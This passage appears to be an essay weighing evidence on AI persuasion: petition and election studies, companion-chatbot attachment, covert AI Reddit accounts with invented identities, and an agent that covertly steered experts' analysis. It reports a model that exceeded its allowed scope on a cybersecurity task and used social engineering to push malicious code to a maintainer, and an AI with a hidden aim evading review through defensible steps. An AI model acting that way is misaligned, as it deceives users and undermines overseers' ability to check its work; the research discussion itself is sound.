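Covert persuasion had only a small effect in the experiment, but it would change more minds than open persuasion if fewer than about 5 per cent of people agreed to an open conversation. If a chatbot had 50 million users in one country, a 1-point effect would mean 500,000 people changing sides on a policy. Both figures depend on an estimated effect that could really be zero, and only whoever controls the chatbot could use this method, not an ordinary campaign. Still, the small effect is more reassuring about individual users than about an electorate.

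### Elections and influence operations

Tadepalli cites the reply rates as part of a broader argument that AI persuasion hardly exists outside laboratories. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the 2026 midterms and admitted that the adverts weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this money and lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

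The reply rates are better evidence than the election results. Adverts move presidential votes by less than a point, whether people or AI make them. Even if AI had made them twice as persuasive, nobody could have separated the extra effect on a national result from the influence of the economy and the candidates, or from errors in the polls. It is also unclear why persuasion by AI should show up as a polling error, because a poll taken after people had changed their minds would record their new opinions.

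Foreign influence operations are a more interesting case because their operators have government money and few scruples. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli recounts that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and none gained a real audience. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

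But these are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and it may have missed subtler ones. The first report is also about models much weaker than today's. Tadepalli adds a more recent example, in which a watchdog group found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that a remark from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. That is a reasonable guess, but fake accounts don't need to persuade anyone by argument. As the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* notes, networks of AI accounts can make it look as if many people agree. A reader who is unmoved by each post may still conclude that the opinion is common.

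### Why attention could matter more than skill

Simon and Tadepalli both think that attention is harder to win than agreement, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports a similar warning from the *Levers* team. A real canvasser, for example, has to keep people from closing the door. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments trust the source by default, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't feel very strongly about the subject.

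Engagement and persuasiveness count equally in the harm formula, but engagement varies far more. In the contest with elite debaters, persuaders ranging from random members of the public to leading AI models moved opinion by between 4.7 and 13.9 points, a threefold range. Engagement runs from about 1 per cent for a text from a stranger to nearly 100 per cent for a paid participant, a hundredfold range. A campaign would therefore do better with an average volunteer who gets a 10 per cent response rate than with the best persuader in the world at 1 per cent.

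Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included this in a cost estimate. They divide persuasion into a "receive" step, in which the message reaches someone, and an "accept" step, in which it convinces them. Once they include the price of reaching people, according to Simon, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. In the phishing trial, AI cut the cost of researching and writing a personal email by more than 99 per cent. Here it cuts the total cost by only a quarter to a half, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

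People may also resent the attempt to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to imagine that a campaign on the other side of an issue had contacted them, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. Respondents in both Britain and the United States penalized campaigns for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

The attention argument is strongest for elections and much weaker for fraud. A campaign needs to reach a large share of the voters in one place before a fixed date, and each vote is worth perhaps a few hundred dollars to it. A swindler can approach anyone at any time and may take $40,000 from one victim. If a swindler contacts a million people and only 0.9 per cent respond, that still leads to 9,000 conversations. Human fraudsters have always faced low engagement too, so it can't be a reason to think AI will do less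 damage than they do.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Most of this research measures opinions, but harm usually requires someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether changes in opinion and changes in action go together. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who completed the signing process, which meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation.

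The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who chatted to an AI about something neutral. In the first experiment they also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation.

Surprisingly, the conversations that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that got the most people to sign it. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18, and both correlations are too small to distinguish from zero.

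The table compares three of those strategies. The first relied on facts about the issue. The second got people to plan exactly when and how they would act. The third let the AI choose among all the techniques in the experiment.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Any combination of techniques | 23.7 points |

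Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign the petition. The groups that said they had learned the most changed their opinions the most (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but learning had no clear relationship with signing (r = −0.15). The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

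These correlations come from only 15 and 8 data points, so they are imprecise. With 15 points, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. But the result for facts is consistent across both experiments and hard to dismiss.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found something similar with household budgets. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The AI generally advised people to cut back. Its advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their explanations of inflation and their grasp of economics largely unchanged.

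This is mixed news for the survival argument. The AI's lead over elite debaters came from packing conversations with facts, and that lead may not carry over to getting people to act. The best strategy for getting signatures was only about 50% more effective than the worst, so choosing the right technique seems to matter less than starting the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to encounter it and engage with it.

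On the other hand, we can no longer assume that a small effect on opinions means a small effect on behaviour. Swindlers rarely need to win over people who disagree with them. Victims of investment fraud already want to be richer, and victims of romance fraud already want company, so they resemble the petition's existing supporters more than its critics. In experiments that measured actual donations to charity, AI did nearly three times as well as human professionals.

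### What an AI has besides skill

An AI no more skilled than an average swindler could still do far more damage, because it could hold 10,000 conversations at once, at any hour, and remember what each person said about a late husband or an estranged son. This would be true even if greater skill did not increase the damage.

People also respond differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others knew they were talking to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who knew they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought of an AI's position as fixed by its programming, so they saw little point in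 trying to change it.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message had almost no effect in the experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues. But their participants only read a written argument and couldn't argue back. If that explains the difference, an AI gains a small advantage in conversation simply by not being a person, which directly contradicts the fourth premise.

An AI can also pretend to be a person, or many people. In 2025, researchers secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Their paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites expert warnings about malicious actors using AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers stopped after a public outcry, and Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) uses that archive to analyse the identities the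 accounts adopted, their claims to authority and how they aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

According to Linch, the AI accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users. When OpenAI paid people to rate arguments that the same model, GPT-4o, had written for a similar test, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

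The lies may account for part of that gap, but the two tests also differ in other ways. In one, raters judged the quality of arguments, while in the other, the people who had posted the opinions decided whether they had changed their minds. Many Reddit users write a quick comment and leave, so beating 98 per cent of them is less impressive than it sounds. The people on this forum had asked for someone to argue with them, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

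Humans also lie about who they are, but a human impostor has to keep up one false life, while an AI can invent a new one to suit each reader. Linch gives this experiment extra weight because it was unethical, reasoning that real manipulators won't follow research ethics either.

The evidence on personal data gives critics of the fourth premise a weaker argument. In experiments, giving an AI someone's age, sex and politics has added little to its influence. A chatbot that someone has confided in for two years has far more information about them, including which arguments have worked on them before, but nobody has yet measured how much this information would help a manipulator.

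### When people come back by themselves

Users start the conversations with a companion chatbot, so it doesn't have to compete for attention the way a text from a stranger does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed about 2,000 adults who talked to AI systems over four weeks. Gausen reports in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that people sought out the AI more while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. Their emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

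In this study, pleasure and attachment moved in opposite directions. This matters for the survival argument because we might expect people to protect themselves by leaving a relationship that stops being pleasant. The AI wasn't trying to take users' money or change their politics, so the study doesn't show that attached users are easier to manipulate, though that is plausible.

Systems that sought a relationship to a moderate degree produced the strongest attachment, and more eager ones produced less. A sceptic can take this as another sign of a limit, since making a system friendlier eventually stops increasing attachment. It also means that a developer could find the most effective level by testing several. Gausen argues that companies might find that level unintentionally, because training a model on what users prefer in the short term can select for qualities that harm them later.

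Work is another setting where people have already given an AI their attention. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue or end a programme. Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists didn't know about this.

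Participants chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Afterwards, more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

These were experts in their own field, so their capability disadvantage should have been small. They may have been right not to spend much effort on decisions where either answer was defensible, and they might have resisted a bad answer. They may also have gone along with the agent without being convinced. But if an AI with a hidden aim worked through a series of defensible choices, each favoring the same outcome, a reviewer would have trouble finding any single step to object to.

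Both this group and the one in the eight-week experiment used an AI willingly, yet one barely moved and the other followed the AI nearly everywhere. A manipulator seems to gain little from having someone's attention unless that person wants help with the very decision the manipulator cares about. The book buyers in the study by Salvi and colleagues fit this too, since they had come to the chatbot to choose a book. So the users most at risk are probably those who ask an AI what to do about their savings, their health or their vote, rather than those who mention such things in passing.

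### Could an AI get better at winning attention?

Winning a target's attention takes skill, as persuasion also does, though sceptics usually treat attention as a fixed obstacle. In the phishing trial, tailored emails drew more than four times as many clicks as ordinary spam. That is a larger proportional gain than comes from replacing an ordinary person with a leading AI in a policy conversation.

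AI also has an unusual advantage in learning what gets a reply. Suppose 1 per cent of people answer a message. A canvasser might need several months of full-time work to try two openings on 5,000 people each, and could then reliably notice an improvement only if it raised the rate to about 1.4 per cent. A system that sent each version to a million people could detect a rise to 1.03 per cent. Two dozen improvements of that size would double the response rate if they all compounded.

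These effects might not add up for long. People learn to ignore an opening line they have seen often, and phone companies learn to block it. Attention is also scarce, unlike belief. If every campaign and swindler made their messages twice as appealing, people would still have the same number of hours to read them, and most senders would end up about where they started. This will probably limit the effect of cold messages from strangers fairly severely, even if AI gets much better at writing them.

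A capable system can also get people's attention by taking a role in which they have to listen. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes state-linked actors who use AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. People respond to a new colleague far more often than 1 per cent of the time. The paper also describes an incident in the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers review strangers' contributions as part of their job, so the model already had someone who would read what it sent.

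### How good are present systems?

Linch thinks AI systems persuade at or above the level of human professionals on narrow laboratory tasks, and that experiments may even understate what the models can do. But for persuasion in the broad sense, which covers nearly every kind of social influence, Linch's best guess in autumn 2026 was that AI stood somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Linch puts more weight on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world than on a limited set of contrived experiments.

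Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the same gap. Persuasion is one of the few loosely defined tasks for which people can compare test results with real outcomes, and on Tadepalli's reading the test results have not carried over. Others doubt that persuasion can become much more effective. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, thinks that people have practised persuasion for thousands of years and are probably nearer the upper limit of its effectiveness than the lower, Huxiu reports. In the same article, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan points out that earlier scares about new media were mostly exaggerated.

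Real-world results are an imperfect measure of ability, though, because they also depend on opportunity. If AI persuasion has achieved little because few people have used it well, or because voters delete the texts, we can't infer much from that about what the same system could do as someone's financial adviser. Sceptics can fairly reply that an ability nobody has found a way to use is not yet doing any harm.

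Campaigns could help settle part of this disagreement at little cost, since they already have the phone numbers and the software. They could randomly assign voters to receive texts from human volunteers, an older model or a newer one, then measure replies, conversation length and turnout. If the newer model got no more replies than the volunteers, getting voters' attention would look like a real barrier even for more capable systems. If it got several times as many, getting attention would look more like a skill that AI had only begun to learn.
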